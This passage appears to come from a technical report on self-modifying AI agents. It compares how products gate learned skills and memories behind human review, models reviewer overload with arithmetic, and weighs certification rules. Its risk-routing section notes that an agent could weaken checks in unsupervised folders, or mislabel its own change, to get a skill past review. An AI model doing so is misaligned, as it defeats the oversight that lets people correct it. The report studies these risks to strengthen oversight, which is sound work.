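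Zhu and Wang also tried the protocol with two public systems for self-modifying agents. In each, the ledger activated one changed version of the agent and then refused an action by the previous version. In one system, they scripted the change and didn't run the full self-improvement loop. Running it would have shown whether the ledger can keep up with an agent that produces its own successors.

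## How deployed products use human approval, and what reviewers catch

A monitor can keep an agent within its permissions, but it can't decide whether a new skill is worth having. In products that a whole team relies on, a person usually has to approve a change before it takes effect. Personal agents usually apply the change at once and let the user undo it.

### Approval before use

Software teams already approve changes through pull requests, which show colleagues the changed lines and let them comment before anyone merges the change into the live version. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes how Salesforce uses pull requests to improve a skill that writes other skills. Each week, software collects reviewers' comments on newly written skills, and a model identifies recurring complaints. An editing agent then revises the skill-writing skill to prevent those complaints. It may make at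 most five improvements and change at most 100 lines per cycle.

The revised version has to pass three tests. The first checks whether a skill written by that version responds to ten requests that should trigger it and ignores ten that shouldn't, with more than 80 other skills loaded. The second applies 21 fixed format rules, and the third uses models to grade the content. Any regression ends the cycle. Otherwise, software opens a draft pull request that refers to the reviewers' comments, and a person decides whether to merge it. Because the first test uses only 20 requests, a skill that mishandles one request in twenty would still pass it about 36 percent of the time.

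Learning agents also submit pull requests at Warp, which makes tools for programming agents. One of them, Buzz, drafts replies to people who mention the company online. Staff use an emoji to record what they did with each draft, and once a day the agent proposes edits to its own skills. According to Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts*, the reviewer sees the feedback, the principle the agent proposes to change and the exact new wording. Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* explains how customers can set up a similar agent for sorting bug reports. The guide includes no automated test of the new wording on past tasks, so the reviewer is the only check on each change.

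Warp's commercial product, Factories, gathers more evidence before proposing changes. Kodithala explains in *The missing feedback loop for software factories* that models score a quarter of finished runs by default, and that every few hours another agent looks for the causes of low scores and proposes fixes. A person reviews each proposal. If customers want only people to merge changes, Warp advises them to enforce this through the repository's permissions.

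Hermiq, an agent platform, has the most complete procedure of these products. According to Conduction's *Skill learnings and self-improvement*, a model extracts short observations from each run. Software proposes a new version of a skill once 20 lessons have accumulated, when a test fails, or when the owner asks. A scanner discards any draft it rates as dangerous, and nobody can override it. Software then runs the draft and the active version on the same tasks and discards the draft if it scores worse. Surviving drafts go to a reviewer, and if the reviewer edits one, both checks run again. A draft of a skill with no test set can still reach the reviewer, marked as having no test evidence.

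Under this procedure, an observation that recurs in three runs moves into the skill's file of lessons without human review. Conduction says the file's text enters the agent's context, so a lesson could apparently influence the agent before anyone approves it. Recurrence in three runs is also weak confirmation if all three used the same faulty skill.

Anthropic's service for running agents has a feature called dreaming. A model reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, and writes the result to a new store. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the old store stays unchanged, so the developer can inspect the new one and discard it. But the developer has to judge a whole reorganised collection, which is much harder than reading 100 changed lines. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can also skip the review and let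 dreaming update memory automatically.

### Use first, undo later

By default, Claude Code writes notes for itself in local sessions without asking for approval. The user sees a short message that it has saved a memory, and can read, edit or delete the file. This is reasonable for a programmer's own preferences because the notes are small and frequent, and the person they affect can correct them.

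Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a version that the user has to switch on. Software then turns past conversations into memories in the background. A setting can exclude conversations that used web searches or outside tools, which protects against one danger from the previous section, that text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction. OpenAI also advises teams to use ordinary documentation instead of memories for rules that must always apply.

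Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are personal agents that write their own skills. By default, Hermes changes skills without asking, including during a background review after a task. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes an optional setting that holds every change until the user approves it. When the setting is off, the agent can also edit skills in a folder that several tools share, unless file permissions prevent it.

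OpenClaw has replaced default user approval of skill changes with the ability to undo them. An earlier version asked the user by default before the agent could apply a proposed skill. In version 2026.10.4, according to an unofficial guide titled *Skill Workshop*, the background review edited skills directly by default and saved no copy to restore. The next beta removed proposals and began saving a skill's previous version before each change. OpenClaw has since brought back review as an option, and its official documentation, also titled *Skill Workshop*, describes immediate changes as the default.

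Saved versions help only if someone notices a problem in time. OpenClaw keeps the newest ten versions of each skill, so after eleven changes the original is gone. Its notices about learned skills appear in the control panel but, by default, not in the outside messaging channels where many users may be talking to the agent. Learned skills also bypass the lists that otherwise restrict which skills an agent may use.

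IBM's ALTK-Evolve involves people least. Software keeps or drops learned rules based on their scores, and IBM describes no step where a person approves them.

### The products compared

The table records how the makers describe their products. It doesn't show how carefully customers use them.

| Product | What can change without approval | Tests before use | Who approves | What the approver sees | How to withdraw a change |
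|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's skill writer | Test datasets, plugin skills and bot settings that pass automated checks | Triggering, format and content; any regression stops the change | A human reviewer | Changed lines and the pull requests behind them | Repository history; no special procedure |
| Google's quality tool | Nothing | Model graders, before and after the fix | The developer | Test plan, failures and proposed fix | No special procedure |
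| Warp Factories | Nothing, if repository permissions restrict merging | Optional benchmark on fixed tasks | A team member | Changed lines, failed runs, evidence and expected effects | Repository history |
| IBM ALTK-Evolve | All learned rules | Scores for frequency, impact and confidence | Nobody | | Software drops low-scoring rules |
| Hermiq | Lessons that recur in three runs | Security scan, and a comparison with the active version if test tasks exist | A person with review permission | Old and new text, source runs, scan result and score difference | A person restores the old text as a new version |
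| Claude Code notes | All notes | None | Nobody | A message after saving | Edit or delete the file |
| Claude dreaming | Memory, if the developer chooses automatic updates | None described | The developer | The complete new store | Discard it and keep the old store |
| Codex memories | All memories, once the user enables them | None, though software removes secrets | Nobody | Files open to inspection | Stop using memories in one conversation or in all |
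| Hermes Agent | All skills, by default | Optional scan for dangerous patterns | The user, if approval is on | All changed lines | Reject a waiting change, or edit or delete the skill |
| OpenClaw | All learned skills, by default | Format check and security scan | The user, if review is on | The draft, its reason and the changed lines | Undo, or restore a saved version |

Most tests for personal agents check for malformed files or dangerous text. Only the Salesforce, Google and Hermiq procedures routinely measure whether a change affects results, and Google's example does so late. In the cycle that Melnyk and Dai describe, the developer approves the wording of the fix before seeing the new scores.

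### What the makers have measured

Sechdeva reports on seven cycles at Salesforce. Only two of the first six changed anything, and three stopped early because there were too few new comments. The first cycle addressed basic faults in the skill-writing instructions, while the sixth edited only reference files. Sechdeva concludes that the skill was approaching the reviewers' standards and that less was left to fix.

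Fewer comments are weak evidence that the software has improved, because reviewers also comment less when they are busy, trust the software too much, or approve without reading. Sechdeva acknowledges that a team that approves without reading gives the software nothing to learn from. But Salesforce measures success by a decline in repeated comments, and that measure would improve in such a team. An independent check on a sample of finished skills could show whether the software had improved or reviewers were checking its work less carefully.

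By the seventh cycle, Salesforce had changed its rules for the header of each skill file, but the skill writer was still following the old ones. The software scanned 34 pull requests, found ten recurring complaints and made five improvements, the maximum allowed. Reviewers had objected to the outdated guidance in five pull requests, and the software collected their objections and wrote the correction. Sechdeva writes that the system noticed the outdated guidance and no person did, but the software found it through the reviewers' objections.

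Melnyk and Dai tested a travel-planning agent on 25 simulated conversations in which the user changed the plan partway through. The agent ignored the change in 21 percent of the cases that graders checked for this failure, which was only four cases. After developers added three sentences to the agent's instructions, the rate fell to 5 percent. The rerun repeated the evaluation that had prompted the fix, so the improvement is a score on training tasks, as this report uses the term.

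IBM reports that ALTK-Evolve raised success on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-app tasks, by 8.9 percentage points overall and 14.2 points on the hardest tasks. These gains came without a person approving each rule, so approval isn't necessary for learning to help on a benchmark. The figures don't show what a reviewer would have added or removed.

Kodithala reports that Warp merged more than ten self-improvement proposals in a few days. One came after an agent took 275 actions to verify a one-line fix, and it requires agents to inspect a page's structure when they check its appearance. Kodithala doesn't say how many proposals reviewers rejected, or whether the approved ones helped on later tasks.

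### What reviewers catch

Before engineers built the skill writer, reviewers at Salesforce left twelve comments on structure and six on conventions for one new skill. Afterwards, they could spend more time on questions such as whether a new skill would respond to requests meant for an existing one. The time contributors needed to get a skill merged fell from three days to two. Sechdeva doesn't say how many skills this comparison covers, but it makes sense to have software check file names and leave matters that need judgement to people.

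Reviewers can also recognise a lesson that is too narrow. When a Warp employee told Buzz that a draft sounded like marketing, the agent proposed a rule against mentioning prices in the first sentence. The employee meant that an annoyed customer needs sympathy before a sales pitch. Warp therefore tells reviewers to ask whether a proposal states a general principle or is "another specific rule in disguise".

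But a general principle can do more damage than a narrow rule. A reviewer who prefers general wording might approve "always limit results to the relevant period", which would hide the old penicillin allergy. The reviewer needs to ask which requests the rule would handle badly and check that the tests include some of them.

Whether reviewers catch a failure also depends on what they see. In three of the travel agent's four failures, it had stored the user's new request correctly but repeated the old one in its reply. A reviewer who checked only the stored data would have missed these failures. In another case, the user asked for dormitory beds at a particular hostel and didn't get them, but the agent still scored 0.80 because it met four of the grader's five criteria. Approvers should therefore see some complete answers alongside the average score.

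None of the product makers reports how many harmful changes its reviewers stopped or missed, and an approval rate would not show this. If a reviewer receives 200 proposals, ten of them harmful, and rejects ten, the approval rate is 95 percent whether the rejected proposals were all harmful or all good.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly, could also make reviewers less effective. A reviewer who first sees a clean security scan and a higher test score may read the text less critically, even though neither result covers permission or rare errors. Warp designs its summaries to keep review short and make changes easy to merge. This saves time if the summary is right, but the agent that proposes the change also writes the summary. A hospital could ask its clinician to record an opinion on the text before seeing the scores.

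A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch flaws by mixing deliberately flawed changes with real ones and blocking the flawed ones from release. If reviewers caught 30 out of 40, the estimated detection rate would be 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 60 to 86 percent. The planted flaws should include overly general rules and requests for unnecessary access, since software can already find malformed files.

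### How many changes one person can review

Suppose a hospital clinician has two hours a day to review skills proposed by an AI assistant. Reading a whole skill takes five minutes, reading its test results takes another five, and checking a few answers that changed takes ten. At 20 minutes each, the clinician can review six skills a day. The assistant proposes five, which leaves 20 minutes to spare.

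The hospital then extends the assistant to more wards, and the number of proposals grows tenfold to 50 a day. Reviewing them would take 16 hours and 40 minutes. If the clinician keeps working carefully, the queue grows by 44 proposals a day. To finish on time, the clinician could spend only 2.4 minutes on each.

The next table assumes that one proposal in ten is harmful, and that a careful review catches 80 percent of the harmful ones and a hurried review 30 percent. These detection rates are invented.

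| Proposals a day | Reviewers | Minutes per proposal | Harmful proposals a day | Harmful proposals approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

When one clinician reviews ten times as many proposals, they approve 35 times as many harmful ones. Hiring more reviewers keeps the reviews careful but doesn't bring harmful approvals back to their original number, because even careful reviewers miss a fixed share of harmful proposals.

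The alternative is to send people fewer proposals. GRASP's gate accepted 16 percent of its candidates. At that rate, eight of the 50 proposals would reach the clinician, which is still slightly too many. Tests also tend to reject the changes that fail visibly, so the harmful ones that remain may be harder to spot.

Several products limit how many proposed changes can wait for review. Salesforce's software doesn't start a new cycle while an earlier proposal is open, and Hermiq allows one open draft per skill. In OpenClaw's review mode, the background review stops saving new drafts once 50 are waiting. With a surplus of 44 a day, the queue would reach that limit on the second day. All three limits slow the agent's learning when reviewers fall behind, which is safer than letting changes through unreviewed. Hermes Agent instead offers a command that approves every waiting change at once.

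Combining many edits into one proposal also shortens the queue, but it makes the review harder and makes it difficult to tell which edit caused a later problem. Review time is probably better spent on skills than on most individual outputs. Kodithala reports that Warp's own agents helped ship more than 300 pull requests in a week. An error in one of them affects that piece of code, but an error in a skill can affect every later task that uses it.

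### What a person can add

Human reviewers know what the agent is for. Salesforce's reviewers knew that the header rules had changed, while the skill writer was still following the old instructions. Warp cannot test automatically whether a public reply is tactful, and finding out by trial would mean publishing many bad replies, but the people who deal with customers can judge a draft before it is posted.

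A person can also decide whether the agent should have new authority. For the skill that searches a whole ward, that decision belongs to someone responsible for the records. The reviewer doesn't have to predict test scores, and can decide quickly if they can clearly see that the skill widens the search.

Another reason to involve a person is accountability. If a named clinician approved the date-filter skill, the hospital knows whom to ask why. In Hermiq, a reviewer who edits a draft becomes its recorded author. But a signature shows only that somebody was responsible. A clinician with 2.4 minutes per proposal would be blamed for errors they had no time to prevent.

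Human reviewers are least reliable at judging whether a change works. A language model that read single edits could barely predict their effects. People may also find this hard, and fatigue makes their judgment worse. The clinician should therefore spend the available time checking what a change is for, whether it is permitted, and whether it could cause severe errors, and leave its average effect to tests on held-out tasks.

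### Sending only risky changes to a person

If people can't review every change, the hospital has to decide which ones they review. Salesforce sorts changes by where they are stored. Changes to its main folder of skills require a human reviewer. Test datasets, plugin skills and bot settings can go live without one after they pass automated checks, a bot reviews them and someone resolves the comments.

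Where a component is stored is a poor guide to its risk, though it is easy to check. A test dataset can't give a customer a wrong answer, but it can determine whether a faulty skill passes, and bot settings could weaken the automated reviewer. Sechdeva doesn't say whether these datasets and bots are used to check the main skills. If they are, an agent could weaken the checks in the unsupervised folders and then get a skill past them in the supervised one. Zhang and Zhang list changes to approval rules among those that should stop the agent until someone with higher authority agrees.

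The size of a change isn't a much better guide to how dangerous it is. Adding the word "always" to the date-filter skill could hide years of allergies. A daily routine in OpenClaw makes a much larger edit that is probably less dangerous. It shortens one long skill by at least 20 percent and is meant to keep every rule the same. The routine moves whole sections into separate files, and a second model call compares the old and new versions rule by rule. If the comparison still finds a lost or weakened rule after one attempt at repair, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged.

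A model can also classify the risk. In one Claude Code mode, a separate model reviews most of the agent's actions in place of the user, but Claude Code still asks the user about any action that matches a rule the user has set. Learned components could be handled the same way. The hospital would list the changes that always go to a person, such as a new tool, access to more patients, an effect outside the ceiling, or any edit to the tests. A model would classify the rest by risk. The agent that proposes a change shouldn't classify the risk of its own change, since it could describe a new search as a correction to the wording.

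Whether this works depends on how many of the harmful proposals the classifier finds. Suppose it sends the clinician five of the 50 daily proposals, including four of the five harmful ones. The clinician catches 80 percent of those four, or 3.2, so 1.8 harmful changes a day go live, about half as many as with hurried reading of all 50. If only one of the five proposals sent is harmful, 4.2 harmful changes go live, which is worse than hurried reading. On these assumptions, the classifier has to find at least 38 percent of the harmful changes to do better than hurried reading.

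Salesforce hopes to make human review optional once its reviewing bot is reliable enough. The bot learns from how reviewers react to its comments, including which ones they dispute, and from the problems they find that it missed. Without human reviewers, it would lose that feedback, and there might be nobody to object in five pull requests the next time Salesforce changed its rules.

The hospital would therefore need to keep checking some of the changes that the classifier marks as safe. In the better case above, one of the 45 changes marked safe each day is harmful. If the clinician uses the sixth daily slot to check one of them at random, and recognises a harmful change 80 percent of the time, finding the first will take about 56 working days on average. By then, about 56 harmful changes will have gone live without review. More checks would reveal the problem sooner, but each would leave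 the clinician less time to review changes marked as dangerous.

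## Certification rules written for fixed software

A hospital's own staff can decide what its assistant may learn, but some products also need approval from an outside assessor. The assessor examines one version, and customers then rely on the findings for years. Their reliance rests on a simple inference:

1. The assessor examined version V in configuration C and found that it met the requirements.
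2. The product in use is version V in configuration C.
3. The findings therefore apply to the product in use.

The date-filter skill makes the second statement false, and a routine check may not reveal this. The model has the same version number as before, and every program file has the same digital fingerprint, because the skill is a text file in a data folder. But the assistant now answers the potassium question differently, so unchanged weights don't establish that the system is unchanged. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's ability depends on its memory, permissions and recovery procedures as well as its base model.

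Adding the skill library to the fingerprint would reveal the change, but not whether the old findings still hold. Someone must also show that the differences from the examined version don't affect those findings. The rules for security products, EU high-risk systems, US medical devices and aircraft differ mainly in who must show this and when.

### One evaluated build and daily releases

Governments use the Common Criteria, an international standard, to judge the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. A vendor states its security claims, an accredited laboratory tests one version of the product against them, and a national scheme reviews the laboratory's work. Patel (2026) reports in *SoK* that these evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He draws on public records and his own experience performing them.

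The certificate covers only the named version in the tested configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, a customer has to either install it and leave the certified version or keep a version with a known weakness. Schemes can extend a certificate to minor updates, but usually more slowly than attackers act. Customers also leave the certified configuration by accident. An administrator might enable an old encryption method for one client and forget to switch it off, and nothing would warn the customer that the certificate no longer applied.

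With daily releases, the laboratory finishes its work on a build that customers stopped using months earlier. A scheme could instead certify the process that produces the builds and spot-check some of them, or certify a small stable core, but Patel finds that no scheme has a workable version of either.

A learning agent creates the same problem even if its vendor releases nothing. Suppose the hospital's assistant proposes five skills per working day and its gate accepts 16 percent of them, as GRASP's did. During a six-month evaluation of about 130 working days, it would promote

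130 × 5 × 0.16 = 104 changes.

The laboratory's way of testing also doesn't suit learned components. A Common Criteria claim is typically a list, such as twelve encryption methods that a product supports. The laboratory tries each one and may find that the product supports only nine. Nobody can write a similar list of the requests on which a model will apply the date-filter skill. Patel considers it an open question what to claim about machine-learning components and how to check those claims.

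A vendor could keep its certificate by excluding the skill library from the evaluation. The hospital's certificate would then be valid, but it would not cover the skills that shape the assistant's answers. Vendors already assign some security functions to surrounding systems, and Patel warns that enough of these exclusions leave an evaluation with little value.

Patel also proposes a command that reports whether a product is currently in its certified configuration. The assistant could use such a command to compare its skill library with the certified one, so the hospital would at least know when the certificate had stopped applying. Patel's account is qualitative, and his laboratory experience dates from 2019 to 2021, so his account explains how these failures happen but not how often they happen.

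### Changes foreseen under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, or if it has a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or law enforcement. The provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as those for accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

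Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but the provider may not have to repeat all of the earlier work. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's general guide to product rules allows providers to reuse tests and documents for aspects that a change doesn't affect.

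Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The phrase doesn't mention model weights, so it could plausibly cover an agent that writes skills.

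If a clinician approves every skill, the adaptation may no longer be automatic. This probably makes little difference, because the general definition in Article 3(23) also leaves out changes that the provider foresaw or planned. Either way, the provider must have described the change before the system went on the market.

For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. The assistant has such a loop because its answers enter the run records that a model uses to write new skills. The hospital agents that Xiong and colleagues studied repeated stored errors in a similar way. It isn't clear whether an ordinary mistake, such as a missing date filter, counts as a biased output under this article.

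None of these duties applies yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, as amended in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices are still among the products that the Act's high-risk rules cover directly. However, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, allows the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate equally protective product law. The rules for a learning medical device could therefore change again before they take effect.

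Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) noted in May that most of the supporting technical standards were still in preparation. The EU's AI Office was also working on guidelines on substantial modification.

CERRE, a think tank, proposes that those guidelines list the kinds of change that can affect compliance. Its list includes new tools, agent scaffolding, replaced safety filters, different human oversight, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. If the AI Office adopted this list, a provider couldn't treat a learned skill as irrelevant to compliance just because the weights had stayed the same. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

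### Plans authorised in advance for US medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that are consistent with it don't need another submission.

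The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts. The last column shows what they might contain for a version of the hospital assistant that counts as a device.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA asks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and whether they are automatic and the same at every site | Text skills that refine searches for laboratory results, with no new tools and no orders |
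| Modification protocol | Data handling, retraining, tests with pass marks, and release procedures | Comparison with the current and original versions on fresh requests, plus 300 allergy questions with no misses |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | The risk that a filter hides old records, and the allergy tests that guard against it |

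The test size and pass mark in the protocol need to suit the possible harm. Passing 300 allergy questions without a miss shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1 percent, so a stricter limit would need a larger test. If a skill fails its test, the maker shouldn't release it under the plan. Significant changes to the plan generally require a new submission, so the agent can't relax its own pass mark.

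Section 515C allows the FDA to approve a plan for changes to a device only if the device is safe and effective without them. The maker therefore can't sell an assistant that often reports last spring's potassium result instead of the latest one and rely on later learning to fix the problem.

The guidance covers retraining because it was written for trained models. Its structure still suits learned skills fairly well, with the skill-writing procedure taking the place of retraining. The difficult requirement is to describe specific changes, because the maker doesn't yet know what the skills will contain.

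### Aircraft software and learning in operation

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that US and European regulators accept as a way to show compliance. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers trace each requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. After a change, they analyse which parts it affects and verify those parts again.

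DO-178C contains no specific provisions for software that learns in operation. A learned skill would be hard to certify even if engineers installed it while the aircraft was on the ground, because tests that exercise every line of the surrounding program show little about how a model will interpret a new paragraph of instructions.

However, the standard allows some changes without the regulator's review. A manufacturer can designate part of the software as user-modifiable, such as the part that sets the format of an airline's maintenance reports. The airline may then change that part within approved constraints, provided the design prevents the modifiable part from interfering with the fixed part. The regulator reviews the barrier between the two parts.

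A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on machine learning models that developers train and freeze before approval. It excludes learning in operation. EASA began turning this work into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025. An agent with frozen weights and a growing skill library might literally meet the condition that the model is frozen, but it would defeat the purpose of that condition, because its behaviour in service would no longer come from the system that EASA had approved.

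The AI Act adds little direct regulation of AI in aviation. According to Mondaq, it leaves corresponding requirements for AI to be adopted through aviation law. Under the July amendments, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sector laws of this kind are expected to include those requirements "in due course".

### The date-filter skill under the EU and US rules

The hospital needs to know whether the assistant is a regulated product before asking whether the skill is a regulated change. EU guidance on medical software excludes programs that only store records, transmit them or perform a simple search. US law also excludes some record software that isn't intended to interpret or analyse patient records. Looking up a potassium result is close to a simple search. Deciding whether an old note describes a bad reaction to an antibiotic is closer to interpretation, and recommending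 treatment is even further from a simple search.

A high-risk system would still fall under the EU rules if a clinician checked its answers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that status. Under the draft, connected AI systems are also assessed as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by separating the program that writes skills from the one that uses them.

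The table gives the most likely result for five scenarios. In the last four, the assistant is a regulated medical device and, in the EU, a high-risk system already subject to the new duties.

| Facts | Likely EU result | Likely US result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant only finds and displays records | No regulated change | No regulated change |
| The provider's plan describes search skills, and this one passes the plan's tests | Foreseen change | Change allowed under the authorised plan |
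| No plan exists, and the skill only makes the assistant search as its specification already required | Probably no new assessment, but unsettled | The maker records the change without a new submission |
| No plan exists, and the skill changes which allergies the assistant reports | New assessment | New submission |
| A later skill recommends potassium doses, which the assistant was never meant to do | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | New submission |

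In the third row, the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes allows a maker to record a repair without a new submission if the repair only returns the device to its authorised specification. A skill that applies the filter to potassium requests might qualify, but one that also hides the penicillin allergy from 2009 would not, even if its author intended only the repair. The maker can't distinguish the two from the wording alone, so it needs test results before deciding which legal route applies.

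EU law does not settle when a change affects compliance. On a broad reading, any noticeable change in accuracy would count, so even a successful unplanned repair would require a new assessment. CERRE suggests asking whether performance has changed significantly or the change creates new or greater risks. This narrower reading would exempt most successful repairs, and it fits the EU's general product guide, which treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. But until the AI Office publishes its guidelines, a provider that relies on the narrower reading takes a legal risk.

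It is also unclear who is responsible for a learned change. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation can become the provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose or by substantially modifying another party's high-risk system. With the date-filter skill, the vendor designed the learning procedure, the hospital's requests exposed the failure, a model wrote the text, and a clinician approved it. The hospital could plausibly be considered the author of the change because it approved the skill, but the vendor might have foreseen that hospitals would approve such skills. CERRE notes a related gap, in which an agent acquires a high-risk purpose through its own behaviour, without a deliberate decision by its operator.

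A learned skill could bring an older assistant under the Act for the first time. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules apply to systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's explanatory text equates such a change with a substantial modification. A hospital that started using its assistant in 2027 might therefore have no high-risk duties until the assistant learned a skill that counted as a significant design change. Public authorities, which include many European hospitals, have a separate deadline, and Mondaq finds it unclear whether the amendments delay it.

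Whichever reading prevails, the hospital will need a record of each promoted skill and its test results. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify a substantial modification. A promotion log with library versions would do this, but a record of the model's version would not show any of the learned changes.

### Four ways to repair the inference

An assessor could certify the update process. The gate and its tests change far less often than the skills that pass through them, so the assessor has time to examine the gate and tests properly. The experiments with GRASP give some reason to trust a good gate. The EU already assesses part of the process, because providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system with procedures for handling modifications.

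The main objection is that a sound process can still release a bad skill. A doctor needs to know whether today's assistant hides allergies, and a certificate for the process doesn't answer that. Spot checks help only a little. If 2 of 100 promoted skills are harmful and an assessor examines ten at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful skill is

1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.19.

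The FDA tried a broader version of this idea with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, in a pilot that began in 2017. It assessed the companies' quality practices so that their software might need less review before sale. In its final report in September 2022, the FDA concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation. Congress has since authorised a narrower substitute, predetermined change control plans. The FDA's acceptance of a plan is evidence that its reviewers found the procedure adequate, but it doesn't establish that the later changes helped patients.

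**Assessors can certify a stable core with limits around it.** They examine fixed code that restricts what any skill can do. The effect ceiling and the barrier around user-modifiable software in aircraft both work this way. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design for vehicles and robots. A learned controller does the normal work while a monitor watches it, and a simpler controller with verified behaviour takes over if the monitor detects danger. The assessor then doesn't need to predict what the learned controller will do.

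This works best when software can recognise the danger. A monitor can stop the assistant from opening another patient's record, but it would not catch an answer that leaves out an allergy, because the omission breaks no access rule. The hospital could fix that problem by having ordinary code display the full allergy list beside every answer about medication, but somebody would have to anticipate each further type of omission and add a separate safeguard for it.

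Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and do not test a certified system. The closest experiment in an agent that learns skills is Zhang and colleagues' test of an action checker, which prevented many unsafe actions but far from all. The checker was not a verified core, so the result is only a rough guide to what a verified core could achieve.

Developers can keep a continuously updated assurance case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. For the hospital, one claim might be that the assistant reports every recorded allergy, supported by test results for version 41 of the skill library. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for keeping the argument current. Monitors reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence drops below a threshold.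 After an update, an analysis marks each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence where needed, starting with the claims that matter most or take the least effort to check.

This could avoid much repeated testing, because a change to one function wouldn't invalidate the evidence for everything else. But the analysis has to identify which claims a change affects. The date-filter skill's description mentions laboratory results, so the software might reopen the claim about potassium and leave the allergy claim marked as valid. Links between claims and parts of a formal model are fairly precise, but a language model may apply an English instruction almost anywhere.

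Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design phase, which they demonstrated on an example robot that inspects a nuclear store. Their software regenerates parts of the argument when one kind of formal analysis changes, but engineers still link the results of another kind by hand. They did not build the phases that monitor the robot in use and handle later updates, which a learning agent would need most.

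The hospital can freeze the assistant and recertify it, so that the original inference holds without any new legal theory. A copy of the assistant can keep learning from past requests without affecting patients, and every three months the hospital can submit the best skills as one new version. The assessor then sees the exact library doctors will use, including any conflicts between its skills.

Freezing delays fixes. If the assistant starts omitting results because the laboratory has renamed a test, doctors may have to work around the fault until the next certified version. Common Criteria certification has in effect been a long trial of this approach, and it led to Patel's choice between patching a product and keeping its certificate. Freezing also requires a fixed model, which the hospital can't guarantee if a supplier runs the model over the internet.

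These approaches can be combined. For instance, a fixed core can limit the worst effects, while an authorised process handles small changes and all other changes wait for a new assessment. The hospital still has to decide which changes are small enough for the authorised process.

### Whether a plan can cover skills nobody foresaw

A plan can't include the text of a skill that doesn't exist yet, so it can only describe a class of skills and the tests they must pass. With a class as broad as "any skill that improves answers", almost every change would count as foreseen, and the plan would hardly meet the FDA's request for specific modifications. A list of exact wordings would be specific but useless for an agent that learns. A workable class has to fall between the two, such as text skills that narrow laboratory searches by date, ward or specimen, using only the tools the assistant already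 has.

European providers have an incentive to describe the class broadly, because a broad description saves them work after the sale. CERRE observes that the scope of the initial assessment determines who has to reassess what later. But a broader description also means the initial assessment has to support a broader claim. If the assessor tested only date filters, the hospital has little reason to trust the same procedure with skills that merge duplicate patient records.

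A plan also needs to limit gradual decline if its gate allows small losses in accuracy. If each new skill may lower accuracy by half a point, 20 promotions could leave the assistant 10 points less accurate than the version the assessor approved, even though every promotion followed the plan. The protocol should therefore compare each candidate with the approved version as well as the current one.

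Even then, a change that stays within its plan can cause problems in other systems. In a hospital example from CERRE, one system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds for patients after their operations. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, improving its estimates for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores outside the range on which its provider validated it, so its alarms may become less reliable even though it has not changed. A plan should list the systems that use the assistant's output and include them in the tests.

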